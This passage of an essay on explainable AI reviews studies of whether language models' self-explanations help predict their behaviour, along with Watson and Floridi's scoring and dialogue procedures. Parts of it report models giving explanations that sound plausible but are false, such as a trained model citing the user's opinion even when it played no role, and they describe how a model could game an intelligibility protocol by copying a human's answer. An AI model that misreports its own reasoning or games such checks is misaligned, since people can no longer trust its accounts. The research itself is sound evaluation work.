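Another approach is to skip g and compare Alice's predictions with f directly. This measures *simulatability*, which is how well someone given an explanation can predict the model's output on other inputs. Researchers have recently measured it for large language models, which can explain their answers in words. Comparing h with g is difficult for such explanations, because a sentence like "the patient's age was the main factor" does not determine an output for every other patient. The direct comparison avoids this problem, but when a prediction is wrong, it doesn't show whether the explanation was false or the reader misunderstood it.

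The largest positive result comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 language models short descriptions of cases, such as a patient who may have heart disease or an employee who may resign, and asked for a yes-or-no judgment and an explanation. Another language model, the predictor, then had to predict the original model's answer to a second case that differed from the first in at most two features. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it, and was given the original case and answer both times.

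Across 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, the explanations improved prediction for all 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, average accuracy rose from 72.5% to about 82%, which is roughly a third of the improvement that was possible. The gain depended a good deal on the predictor:

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
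|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% |
| gemma-3-27B-it | 68.2% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% |
| gemini-3-flash | 79.4% | 84.2% |

Some of the improvement came from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without explanations, they predicted too often that the answer would change. When the answer stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b predicted a change 35% of the time without the explanation and 18% of the time with it.

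Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations achieved about 30% to 36% of the possible improvement, depending on the family, and the replacements about 28% to 33%. The models' own explanations did better in every family, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But the difference is small, so any sensible explanation of the same answer seems to provide most of the benefit.

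Between about 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle is very easy to follow, but anyone who applied it would have wrongly predicted that GPT-5.2 would continue again.

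In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested people as well as language models. They used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and then altered them, for example by replacing a key word or changing "all" to "some". Explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 0.30 on average and a stronger one's by about 0.15.

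These gains are larger than those of Mayne and colleagues, but they may partly reflect a greater willingness to guess. On one type of question, the weaker model's accuracy without explanations was only 0.405, worse than a coin toss. Hong and Roth report both how often the predictors guessed and how often they were right, which suggests that declining to guess counted against them. Human participants also did better with explanations when they predicted how a "robot" (in fact GPT-4) would answer variations on 50 questions.

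*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. The researchers looked for unexpected behaviour in language models' responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, a user asked for an explanation of a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min), and Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 out of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two parameters a and b, the model made the mistake in only 1 attempt out of 30, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

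Each such experiment shows whether a given edit changes the behaviour, so it provides a what-if question with a known answer. The researchers put these questions to five language models of varying strength, called simulators. A simulator always saw the original prompt and response, and sometimes also the responding model's explanation of what it had done. The explanations came from two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. Without special training, these models gave explanations that did not help the simulators. The researchers then trained each model on more than 20,000 reports of the experiments' findings. The trained models' explanations helped weak simulators but made strong ones worse at answering the questions.

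A further test by Karvonen and colleagues suggests why. They gave the models moral questions in which the user had already stated an opinion, then asked the models to explain their answers. The trained Qwen3-8B attributed its answer to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where that opinion had made the difference, but also in 82% of the cases where it had not. It had learned to produce the kind of explanation found in the reports, but had barely learned to tell when that explanation was true. The larger model did better, with 61% and 31% respectively.

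The study also gave descriptions of a model's internal activity to a strong predictor. The descriptions came from three different methods, and none of them improved its predictions.

### Why the results differ

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the difference. Mayne and colleagues' cases are short lists of features, of which at most two change, so an explanation that names the important features will often apply directly to the new case. A real conversation can be long, with many possible causes of a strange response, and the explanation may not mention the edit being tested. The researchers also chose the behaviour because it was unexpected, and even the edits that made no difference had seemed promising enough to test, so a plausible explanation is more likely to be wrong.

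How much an explanation helps also depends on how accurate the predictor is without it. Suppose an explanation points to the right answer 75% of the time and the predictor always follows it. A predictor who would have been right 65% of the time alone gains 10 points, while one who would have been right 85% of the time loses 10. Real predictors presumably combine the explanation with their own judgment, which would explain why even the strongest in the table gained something. But in both positive studies, stronger predictors gained only about half as much. If the explanations were wrong more often, strong predictors could plausibly become less accurate by using them.

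A test with a weak predictor is therefore a poor guide to how much an explanation will help a strong one. It is also unclear how far results with language models carry over to people. Of these three studies, only Hong and Roth's included human predictors, and it used fairly few questions.

### Simple for whom

Watson and Floridi doubt that simplicity exists independently of the person judging it. They argue that even if an absolute measure ranked one explanation as simpler, this would be of little use to Alice if she understood the other one better. That is a good reason to test Alice's understanding, but it doesn't show that there is no absolute measure. Kolmogorov complexity comes close to being one, although it doesn't measure how well a person can follow an explanation.

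Readers also have a lot in common. No one can work through a hundred million parameters by hand, and Watson and Floridi cite psychological studies suggesting that people find rule lists especially easy to understand. When Mayne and colleagues compared how their five predictors ranked the 18 models, the agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). This evidence is indirect, since the rankings concern how well the predictors anticipated f and all the predictors were language models, but it suggests that an explanation that helps one reader will often help another. So even if complexity is relative to a reader, it may not vary much among similar readers.

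A public certificate of simplicity would still have to state who the readers were, how much time they had, what tools they could use, and which inputs were on the test. If a regulator gave the test to a sample of loan applicants, an average complexity of 0.10 could mean that everyone got a tenth of the answers wrong, or that nine people in ten got everything right and the tenth got everything wrong. Reporting the proportion of people who stayed within the limit would be better, but Alice still could not be sure she would be one of them. A regulator could instead certify that an explanation has at most five conditions, which anyone can check, but this would guarantee only that the explanation was short.

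Accuracy is easier to certify publicly because it does not depend on the reader. An authority with access to f could certify, without knowing anything about Alice, that g disagrees with f on at most 5% of a stated set of inputs. Alice could then take a test of how well she predicts g on inputs drawn from the same set, without seeing the formula. If she mispredicted g on 10% of the whole set, she would be wrong about f on at most 15% of it.

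## Relevance as value for a decision

An explanation can be accurate and simple but omit the fact that matters most to the person asking. Watson and Floridi's *The Explanation Game* gives the example of a biased bank that lends only to applicants who are white or wealthy, in a place where the law prohibits discrimination by race but not by wealth. Alice, who is poor and black, asks why the bank refused her, and the bank cites her finances.

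The answer is true, since a wealthy black applicant would have got the loan. But a poor white applicant would have got it too, so the bank could just as truthfully have said that it refused her because of her race. Watson and Floridi call this problem *counterfactual eclipse*. It occurs when an explanation focuses on facts that don't improve the questioner's understanding or future choices, and so overshadows the facts that matter to her. They warn that if we judge explanations only on accuracy and simplicity, a bank can get away with racist lending as long as it finds some other fault with each black applicant.

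### The wealth rule and the race rule

Suppose Bob can explain the refusal with either of two rules:

| Applicant | Bank's model | Wealth rule | Race rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy and white | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| Wealthy and black | Approves | Approves | Refuses |
| Poor and white | Approves | Refuses | Approves |
| Poor and black | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, each rule is wrong for 25% of applicants. Each rule has only one condition, so Alice can predict its outputs perfectly and its complexity is 0. The error and complexity scores therefore give no reason to prefer one rule over the other.

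The relevance score brings in Alice's decision, which is whether to sue. It uses *expected utility*, the standard way of valuing a choice whose outcome is uncertain. One gives each possible result a number for how good it would be, multiplies each number by the probability of that result, and adds them up. For Alice, suing is worth 5 if race was the cause of the refusal and −1 if wealth was, while not suing is worth 0 in either case. She starts out thinking the two causes equally likely. Watson and Floridi stipulate that each rule makes her 90% confident in the cause it names, so the expected utility of suing is

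- after the wealth rule: 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4
- after the race rule: 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 5 = 4.4

The relevance of an explanation is the expected utility of the best action Alice can take given that explanation. Given the race rule, her best action is to sue, so the rule's relevance is 4.4. Given the wealth rule, suing has an expected utility of −0.4, so her best action is not to sue and the rule's relevance is 0. Watson and Floridi multiply relevance by −1 to get the irrelevance score, and they call an explanation *ε₃-relevant* if its irrelevance is at most ε₃. They conclude that the race rule is the better explanation because it is more relevant and no worse in other respects.

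Someone with other plans could reach the opposite result. Suppose Alice doesn't want to sue but is deciding whether to save up and apply again. Suppose also that saving is worth 5 to her if wealth was the cause and −1 if race was. The wealth rule would then score 4.4 and the race rule 0.

The 90% figures are not derived from anything in the example. By Bayes' theorem, hearing the race rule should raise Alice's probability that race is the cause from 50% to 90% only if she was nine times as likely to hear that rule if race is the cause as if wealth is. But Bob could have offered her either rule about this bank and reported the same error for both.

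### Giving both reasons

Bob could also tell Alice the full rule, that the bank refuses applicants who are both poor and black. This rule has zero error. It has two conditions instead of one, but she could probably apply it easily.

The full rule's relevance is harder to calculate, because the utilities are defined as if wealth and race were alternative causes, and at this bank both made a difference. Alice would have got the loan if she had been white, and also if she had been wealthy. If a court would need to know only that she would have got it if white, Alice can be certain from the full rule that she would win, and suing is worth 5. The full rule then does better than the race rule on error and relevance and no worse on complexity, so neither of the simpler rules is among the best trade-offs. If a court would excuse the bank because her finances also counted against her, suing would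 be worth less.

The race rule could also hurt her case in court. It implies that the bank refuses wealthy black applicants, and the bank could disprove that by identifying wealthy black applicants it has accepted.

In this example, Bob can avoid eclipse just by giving the whole rule, which is short. Relevance matters more when a model uses hundreds of features and he has to leave out most of them to keep the explanation simple. Alice's decision then gives him a reason to keep some features rather than others.

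### Good news and useful news

The relevance score has some further problems that Watson and Floridi don't discuss, though they follow from their own numbers by simple arithmetic.

Before Alice hears any explanation, suing is already worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 5 = 2. The wealth rule scores 0, so by this measure she would be better off if Bob said nothing. But if the 90% figures are right, the wealth rule is more useful than the race rule. Without it she would sue, which is worth −0.4 under her new beliefs, so the rule raises her expected payoff by 0.4. The race rule scores 4.4 but doesn't change her decision, because she was going to sue anyway. The score measures how good her prospects look after the explanation rather than how much the explanation improved her decision.

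The same thing happens in the example that Watson and Floridi use to introduce expected utility. Jones is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it is worth 1 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving it at home is worth −2 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If he thinks rain and no rain are equally likely, taking it is worth 0 and leaving it is worth −1, so he takes it. Then he hears a forecast that gives a 10% chance of rain. Taking the umbrella is now worth −0.8 and leaving it −0.2, so he leaves it. The forecast has helped him, but the expected utility of his best action has fallen from 0 to −0.2.

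False explanations can also score well. A different bank might look only at wealth. If Bob tells Alice that race was the reason and she becomes 90% confident of it, his explanation has a relevance of 4.4, even though she will lose 1 by suing. The true explanation would score 0. Watson and Floridi say that Alice will tend to choose the right action if her probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the things she believes with 90% confidence are true. But the score depends on her beliefs whether or not they are well calibrated.

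The error score gives some protection here. At the bank that looks only at wealth, the race rule mispredicts the decision for half of the applicants if all four kinds are equally common, so it would fail any reasonable error limit. But if 90% of applicants are either wealthy and white or poor and black, the rule mispredicts the decision for only 10% and might pass.

The limit ε₃ is also difficult to set. Adding 10 to each of Alice's utilities changes none of her decisions but raises the relevance of every explanation by 10. So a limit on irrelevance has no meaning until someone decides what counts as zero.

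### The value of information

Decision theory has a standard measure, the *value of information*, that avoids most of these problems. It is the expected utility of deciding with the information, averaged over everything one might learn, minus the expected utility of deciding without it.

Suppose Alice can consult a source that names the true cause of her refusal 90% of the time, whichever cause that is. Since she thinks the causes equally likely, she is equally likely to hear "race", in which case she sues and expects 4.4, or "wealth", in which case she drops the matter and gets 0. On average she expects 2.2. Without the source she would sue and expect 2, so the information is worth 2.2 − 2 = 0.2. Adding 10 to all her utilities would leave this difference unchanged, because the tens cancel.

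It is worth so little because suing is a good bet for Alice whenever the probability that race was the cause is above 1 in 6. Information can help her only by lowering that probability below 1 in 6. An 80% reliable source is therefore worth nothing to her, because even if it gives wealth as the cause, there is still a 20% chance that the cause was race. A perfectly reliable source would be worth 0.5.

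This also partly answers the objection that the procedure demands too much of Alice because few people can state exact probabilities and utilities. Watson and Floridi reply that she can start with vague figures and refine them. In this case, she mainly needs to judge whether the chance that race was the cause is above 1 in 6.

The value of information also depends on how the explainer chooses what to say. If the biased bank would cite finances to every poor applicant, however much race affected the decision, its answer contains no information about race. Alice will ignore the answer and sue if she knows this, but if she trusts the bank, she will drop a case she might have won.

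The value of information is an average over what Alice might hear, so it applies to a source or a method of explanation, not to a single explanation. A single explanation can be scored by how much better her new choice is than her old one, judged by her new beliefs. This score is 0.4 for the wealth rule and 0 for the race rule, and their average is again 0.2.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

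In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use the value of information to evaluate explanations across many cases where the right answer is known. They define three quantities.

The *theoretical value* is how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with all the features of each case than with only the overall frequency of each outcome. The ideal decision-maker knows exactly how features and outcomes are statistically related and always chooses the best action. The theoretical value does not depend on the explanation. When this value is small, no explanation is likely to help much with that decision.

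The *human-complementary value* is the part of this potential improvement that people's decisions without an explanation do not already capture. The *behavioural value* is how much better people actually do, on average, when they receive the explanation. Researchers can measure this by randomly choosing who receives it.

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has the features and the prediction, because the explanation is computed from them. If explanations help people, it must be because people find it hard to use the information they already have.

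This result applies to a doctor who has the patient's X-ray and wants to know whether the patient is ill, but not to Alice, who is uncertain about the bank's model. She knows that she is poor and black and that the bank refused her, but she can't infer from this which rule the bank uses. Bob can find out by querying the model on other applicants, so his explanation could give even an ideal Alice new information.

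Guo and colleagues used hospital records and chest X-rays to study the decision whether to do a biopsy. The theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what the ideal decision-maker would score without information about the patient. The explanations alone contained only a small part of this value, although examples of similar patients contained more than the feature weights from LIME or SHAP. No doctors took part, because the researchers used a rule to infer the human decisions from radiology reports.

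They also reanalysed two earlier experiments with human participants. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, and were poor at it on their own, capturing only about a fifth of the theoretical value. The explanations improved their accuracy:

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Important words highlighted | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
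| Similar reviews shown | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Random words highlighted | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

In the last row, randomly chosen highlights helped almost as much as the real ones, even though they contain no information about how the model works. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from something else, perhaps from participants reading more carefully or trusting the model's prediction more. A positive behavioural value alone does not show that an explanation is good, so experiments need a placebo, such as random highlights, for comparison.

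In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. Four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues found that nearly all of the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and they say their method would have predicted the disappointing result. That is plausible, but they already knew the result when they did the analysis, so a forecast made before a new experiment would be better evidence.

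The last test was an audit to determine whether a small language model's training data had contained toxic comments. The explanations described up to five patterns in the model's internal activity. In theory, three patterns provided nearly all the useful information. In practice, explanations with one or two patterns did not improve decisions, while three patterns improved them by 2 points and five by 4 points. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, made these decisions in place of humans, so the result may not apply to human auditors.

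Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, which found that adding explanations did not significantly improve the decisions people made with the help of AI.

All three quantities depend on the utilities, which are often unknown or disputed. Guo and colleagues suggest calculating an explanation's value over a wide range of possible utilities and reporting the worst case. Sometimes one explanation is at least as valuable as another for every possible decision. The biased bank's full rule is at least as valuable as the wealth rule or the race rule in this sense, because an ideal reader could work out either of them from it, so Bob could prefer the full rule without knowing Alice's plans.

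### The contrast missing from LIME and SHAP

When Bob can't give a complete explanation, he needs to know what Alice wants to know, beginning with her contrast outcome. Watson and Floridi object that neither LIME nor SHAP lets the user specify one. Both use the average prediction by default, which suits a patient with a rare diagnosis who wants to know what sets her apart from most other patients. But this default implies there is nothing to explain about an average prediction, and someone with an average credit score may well want to know why it isn't better.

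*Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2021) gives an example using a public set of German credit records. Ruth's predicted chance of being a good borrower is 0.73, just below the bank's threshold of 0.74. The average prediction is 0.70, so her SHAP values add up to 0.03. They explain why she did slightly better than average, but she wants to know why she fell short of the threshold.

The problem is SHAP's default baseline. SHAP's calculations, which use Shapley values, work equally well with a different baseline, such as the approved applicant in the Wells Fargo method.

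### Choosing the comparison to suit the questioner

Watson proposes choosing the baseline according to the user's interests. The user specifies the outcomes she wants to compare hers with, the features she wants to hold fixed, and how the other features may vary. The cases that meet these conditions form a *relevant subspace*, which serves as the comparison group for calculating Shapley values. The user can try several groups, and the method keeps the one with the highest *reward*, the expected utility of her best action given the resulting explanation. Watson calls the result *rational Shapley values*.

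Ruth is compared with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics. The length of her loan, about twice the group's average, counted against her, while the amount she asked for counted slightly in her favour. This is much more useful to her than an explanation of why she did better than average. She can also check it by querying the model with a shorter loan.

The reward formula does not quite capture this benefit, however. For Ruth, asking for a smaller loan and repaying it sooner are each worth 2 if the bank approves and −1 if it doesn't. The formula uses the same probability of approval for every action, so it always rates these two options equally. The explanation can help her choose between them only if the formula lets the probability of approval depend on which change she makes.

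Another of Watson's examples has the same difficulty. Bert and Ernie have identical medical records and a high predicted risk from diabetes, but Bert won't give up bread and pasta, and Ernie won't give up meat. The method uses a different comparison group for each man. It gives body mass index and blood pressure weights of 95 and 29 for Bert, and 43 and 67 for Ernie. Watson presents these as two routes to lower risk, a low-fat diet for Bert and a low-carb diet for Ernie. But according to the stated utilities, Bert is better off with the low-fat diet whether or not his predicted risk falls, and Ernie with the low-carb diet, so by the formula no explanation could change what either of them does.

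The reward is essentially the relevance score, so it too favours good news. Watson's study of COMPAS, the secret model for predicting reoffending, shows this. He trained a substitute model on public records from Broward County, Florida, and looked at the 264 defendants with the highest predicted risk. Of these, 94% were African American, compared with 60% of all defendants in the data. He compared them with 356 lower-risk defendants aged 33 or under who had at least one previous offence. The gap between the weights that race received for black and white defendants was significantly larger with this comparison group than with the full data.

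Watson then imagines a 21-year-old black defendant deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS, with the same utilities and evenly split starting beliefs as Alice. Suing is the better choice under both the ordinary and the rational Shapley values. Watson prefers the rational ones because they make the defendant more confident of bias and so give a higher expected reward. But the defendant would sue either way, so the extra confidence has no value for this decision. The two calculations also use the same substitute model and differ only in the comparison group.

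Watson considers the objection that users could search for a comparison group that supports what they already want to believe. He replies that sometimes no cases will meet the user's conditions, that statistical tests will flag results based on a handful of cases, and that stating the conditions openly makes manipulation harder. These safeguards are reasonable against a dishonest user, but they don't help when the method itself picks the group with the highest reward, because an honest user who follows it will also get the comparison that makes her prospects look best. It would be safer to fix the comparison group before seeing any results, or to choose it by how much it is expected to improve her decision.

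## The question-and-answer procedure

The three scores depend on choices made before scoring starts, such as which variables to use and which inputs count as close to Alice's. In Watson and Floridi's procedure, Alice or Bob makes each of these choices in a set order. *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (Watson, 2021) breaks a round into nine steps. Bob can skip two of them unless Alice asks about something that is not a model input.

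### What Alice and Bob decide first

Watson and Floridi illustrate the procedure with MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each an image of 28 × 28 grey pixels. A model reads a 1 as a 7, and Alice wants to know why, because she has to decide whether to put the model to use. With some invented details to complete the example, she tells Bob the following:

- *Contrast outcome:* she expected a 1.
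- *Level of abstraction:* she wants to talk about pen strokes, not 784 pixels.
- *Actions:* she can deploy the model or hold it back.
- *Hypotheses:* the model went wrong either because the figure has a long stroke at the top or because it slants.
- *Beliefs:* she thinks the two equally likely.
- *Utilities:* deploying is worth 2 if the top stroke was to blame, since few people write a 1 that way, and −6 if the slant was, since many people do. Holding back is worth 0.

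Without an explanation, deploying the model has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−6) = −2, so she would not deploy it.

Bob chooses one or more families of models to build g from, such as rule lists or linear models with few features. He also chooses a loss function and a kernel. Here he uses short rules, counts their mistakes, and gives equal weight to a few edited versions of the image.

### One round with the misread digit

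Bob starts by translating the problem into Alice's terms. He describes each image by three features: whether the top stroke is long, whether the figure slants, and whether a line crosses the middle, as in many people's 7s. Since Alice's contrast outcome is 1, he also reduces the ten possible answers to "1" and "not 1". Watson and Floridi call this translation perhaps the most consequential step. It must suit Alice's level of abstraction and provide evidence about at least one of her hypotheses.

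Bob then edits the image to get all eight combinations of the features and runs f on each. Suppose these are the results:

| Figure | No line through the middle | Line through the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Long top stroke, slanted | 7 (the original image) | 7 |
| Long top stroke, upright | 7 | 7 |
| Short top stroke, slanted | 1 | 4 |
| Short top stroke, upright | 1 | 4 |

He fits one g from each family. The rule "not 1 if the top stroke is long, otherwise 1" is wrong about the two images that f reads as 4, so its error is 0.25. The rule "not 1 if the top stroke is long or a line crosses the middle, otherwise 1" has an error of 0.

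The comparison is a little unfair to the shorter rule, which picks out exactly the images f classifies as 7. It loses only because Bob's translation groups 4 and 7 as "not 1". Alice asked why the model returned 7 rather than 1, so it would be safer to keep 1, 7 and anything else as three separate answers.

Alice then asks what-if questions about the longer rule. In the nine-step version, she learns g from Bob's answers, and he also reports g's error. g would return "1" if the top stroke were short, but would still return "not 1" if the figure were upright or had a line through the middle. She concludes that the top stroke alone determines g's output, and this becomes her model h.

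Bob tests her on the four combinations she has not asked about. She gets two wrong, so the complexity is 0.5. The errors occur because g returns "not 1" for a figure with a short top stroke and a line through the middle. Each of her questions changed only one feature, so she could not learn from them that either of two features would be enough. She then asks about shortening the top stroke and adding the line together, corrects h, and gets the remaining three combinations right, which reduces the complexity to 0.

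Finally, Alice updates her beliefs. Straightening the figure made no difference but shortening the top stroke did, so suppose she is now 90% confident that the top stroke was the cause. She may keep some doubt because Bob's edits could have changed more than he intended. Deploying the model is now worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−6) = 1.2, so she deploys it. They record an error of 0, a complexity of 0 and an irrelevance of −1.2.

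The two extra steps would be needed if Alice instead suspected that the model does worse on students' handwriting. The MNIST digits were written by American high school students and Census Bureau employees, but the model's input does not include the writer. As with race and postcodes, Bob would first have to train another model to predict the writer from the image.

### Why new rounds change the level of abstraction

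Each round uses a single translation, which limits how accurate any g in that round can be. Suppose Bob collects ten images that all have a long top stroke, a slant and no line through the middle, and f classifies eight of them as 7 and two as 1. Any rule that uses only Alice's three features must give all ten the same answer, so it will be wrong about at least two. More questions will not fix this, so Bob has to start a new round with another feature, perhaps pen thickness. If Alice finds the result too hard to follow, he can go back to a coarser description in the following round.

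The right level also depends on who is asking. Watson imagines Jack, a patient with no symptoms whom a model diagnoses with a rare disease. The treatment is dangerous, so Jack and his doctor both want to know the reason for the diagnosis. Jack hopes to treat the condition by changing his habits and wants an explanation in terms of familiar bodily functions. His doctor wants to recognise the disease earlier in future patients and may prefer one in terms of gene activity. Separate rounds could give each of them a true explanation of the same diagnosis.

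### Explanation as a process

In 2022 Watson argued more generally that an explanation is a process rather than a finished product. Methods such as LIME and SHAP produce one fixed output. Watson follows the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that an explanation is an answer to a question, so its quality depends on what the person asking wanted to know. An answer may also confuse that person or raise a new question, and Watson thinks it naive to assume that adding information to a fixed output will always be enough. He claims that dialogue adapts to each person's questions and earns more trust because people can probe whatever looks odd to them. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) similarly observes that dialogue is fundamental to human explanation but largely absent from the field's techniques.

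In the digit example, however, a single sentence stating Bob's rule would have worked better than the dialogue, in which Alice needed four questions and had formed a wrong idea after three. Bob can volunteer anything he knows about f, and with three yes-or-no features he can answer every possible what-if question with an eight-row table. He can also draw on what people generally prefer. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* cites research suggesting that when several events in a sequence would serve equally well as an explanation, people respond best to the most recent.

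Bob can't work out in advance what Alice has misunderstood or what she will want to know next. Suppose there are 100 facts about a model that an applicant might need, and an explanation has room for five. If every fact is equally likely to be the one she needs, a fixed explanation will include it only 5% of the time, whereas in a dialogue she can ask for it. But if 90% of applicants need one of the same five facts, a fixed explanation is nearly as good and takes much less work. So the case for dialogue depends on how much people's questions vary and on whether they know what to ask.

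Watson's claim about trust seems weaker. Alice puts her questions to g, so she can get dozens of consistent answers even if g is false. She knows from Bob's reported error that g is sometimes wrong, but because that error is an average, she can't tell from it which answers to doubt. She would have better grounds for trust if she could put some of her questions directly to f.

Watson surveyed interactive tools and found few. One let users specify which features the explanation should cover. Another answered questions in ordinary language, but someone had to describe the relevant concepts by hand for each application. Language models have made such conversations much easier to build, but we still need a way to tell whether a conversation has succeeded.

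### Protocols in which both sides explain

Alice only asks questions, but a radiologist may know that a machine is wrong and be able to correct it. *Explainability and the Fourth AI Revolution* (2021) argues that people and machines must explain things to each other, because a machine's ability to give explanations depends on its ability to receive them. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) treats questions and explanations as messages between a person and a machine. It adds an "oracle", a slow and expensive source of answers that neither can refute.

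Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, set out a formal protocol of this kind. Two agents discuss one case at a time. Each sends the other a prediction and an explanation, with a tag that depends on how far it agrees with what it has received:

| Sender's reaction | Tag |
|---|---|
| Agrees with both the prediction and the explanation | Ratify |
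| Agrees with only one, and changes its own view | Revise |
| Agrees with only one, and keeps its own view | Refute |
| Agrees with neither | Reject |

A session is *one-way intelligible* for an agent if that agent ratifies or revises at least once and never rejects. It is *two-way intelligible* if this is true of both agents. The protocol assumes that the agents share a standard for when two predictions match and when two explanations agree. Such a standard is easy to agree on for short logical rules but much harder for ordinary language.

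Baskar and colleagues hold that a person can understand an explanation without accepting it. In one of their examples, a machine classified an X-ray as not showing Covid and gave reasons that included a low probability of cloudy areas in the lungs. A senior radiologist objected that the explanation left out a cloudy area in the upper right lung that was consistent with Covid. Baskar and colleagues count the explanation as intelligible to the radiologist, who understood it well enough to refute it. By contrast, Watson and Floridi's complexity score would test whether the radiologist could predict the machine's conclusions about other X-rays.

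The two procedures also differ in what they explain. Bob is trying to explain what f computes, while the agents in the protocol compare their views of the patient. Suppose a network diagnosed pneumonia from a hospital's mark on the X-ray, but gave the reasons a radiologist would give. The radiologist would ratify its explanation, but Bob would find it inaccurate when he edited out the mark and the diagnosis changed.

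Another difference is how a conversation ends. Alice stops asking questions when she feels ready, which in the digit example was one question too early. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a stricter procedure in which a language model tries to convince a person that a fixed statement is true. After each response, the person runs a prescribed check, then accepts, rejects or asks another question. The number of rounds is limited, requests for clarification count towards the limit, and if the person has not decided by the end, the result is a rejection. Because of this default, wearing the person down with long or unclear answers does not help the model. Watson and Floridi's procedure lacks this protection, but it is less necessary there because Bob is trying to help Alice.

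### Tests with a language model

Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Human-LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, tested the protocol with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. In one experiment, the model diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. A database of experts' diagnoses and reports stood in for the human, and another language model call judged whether two explanations agreed. In another experiment, two chemists with different levels of training each discussed with the model how to synthesise 20 small molecules. A session could last up to ten messages.

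| Sessions out of 20 | X-rays, database | Molecules, first chemist | Molecules, second chemist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way intelligible | 19 | 19 | 17 |
| Human side only ratified or revised | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| Human side only ratified or revised, and revised at least once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine only ratified or revised, and revised at least once | 15 | 8 | 11 |

The X-ray figures are medians of five runs. The zeros for the database mean little because it could not change its answers, but those for the chemists are more informative. Mestha and colleagues found that whenever the human side only ratified or revised, both sides had agreed at once, so these sessions are no evidence that either side learned anything. In a further set of 20 sessions on molecules, the two sides agreed almost at once in 8 and after some refuting and revising in 7 more.

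A machine could do well on this measure without understanding anything, so the top row of the table is less impressive than it looks. If the machine gives a wrong answer and the human refutes it, the machine can "revise" by copying the human's answer. Both then ratify, and the session counts as two-way intelligible. The implementation also allows rejections only after a minimum number of messages, so a short session may have had no chance to fail.

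In the X-ray experiment, the researchers partly guarded against copying by letting the machine revise only if this improved its accuracy on a separate set of cases. The sessions with the two chemists had no such check, and Mestha and colleagues report that a human's response could then count as intelligible to the machine even if the machine performed no better. The first chemist, who knew less chemistry but more computing than the second, had more intelligible sessions. The researchers attribute this difference to chance, since the language model can propose very different plans for the same molecule.

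This evidence suggests that the protocol records agreement. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a review of communication protocols for AI agents, goes further than the evidence supports when it describes the protocol as a way to capture and measure mutual understanding. Mestha and colleagues did not measure whether the chemists performed better afterwards, because it is hard to set a baseline for specialists with different expertise.

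An experiment could test whether dialogue helps people understand a model. Some participants would read Bob's rule, others would question him for the same length of time, and both groups would then predict f on new cases. A third group could question an explainer whose answers are unrelated to f, as a placebo like the random highlights in the hotel-review experiment.

### An idealised questioner

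One objection is that Alice has to know a great deal before she starts. She must supply everything in the list above, then update her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Watson and Floridi reply that Alice can be a team, that idealisations are useful in science, that people often do start with a suspicion and a decision to make, and that Alice can get her utilities by ranking the possible results.

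Alice also has to say how much worse one result is than another, because the same ranking can support opposite decisions. Suppose her best result is deploying the model when the top stroke was to blame, her second best is holding it back, and her worst is deploying it when the slant was to blame. Utilities of 2, 0 and −6 fit this ranking, but so do 2, 0 and −1. If she thinks the two causes are equally likely, deploying has an expected utility of −2 with the first set and 0.5 with the second. Holding back has a utility of 0 in both, so she should hold the model back with the first set and deploy it with the second.

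Small failures of rationality can also lead to bad decisions. Alice deployed the model because she was 90% confident that the top stroke was responsible. If her evidence justified only 70% confidence, deploying had an expected value of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−6) = −0.4, and she should have held the model back. A hospital could employ a statistician to catch such mistakes, but a refused loan applicant usually can't. For the applicant, the procedure is better seen as a standard for judging explanations than as something to carry out herself.

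### Explaining the explanation

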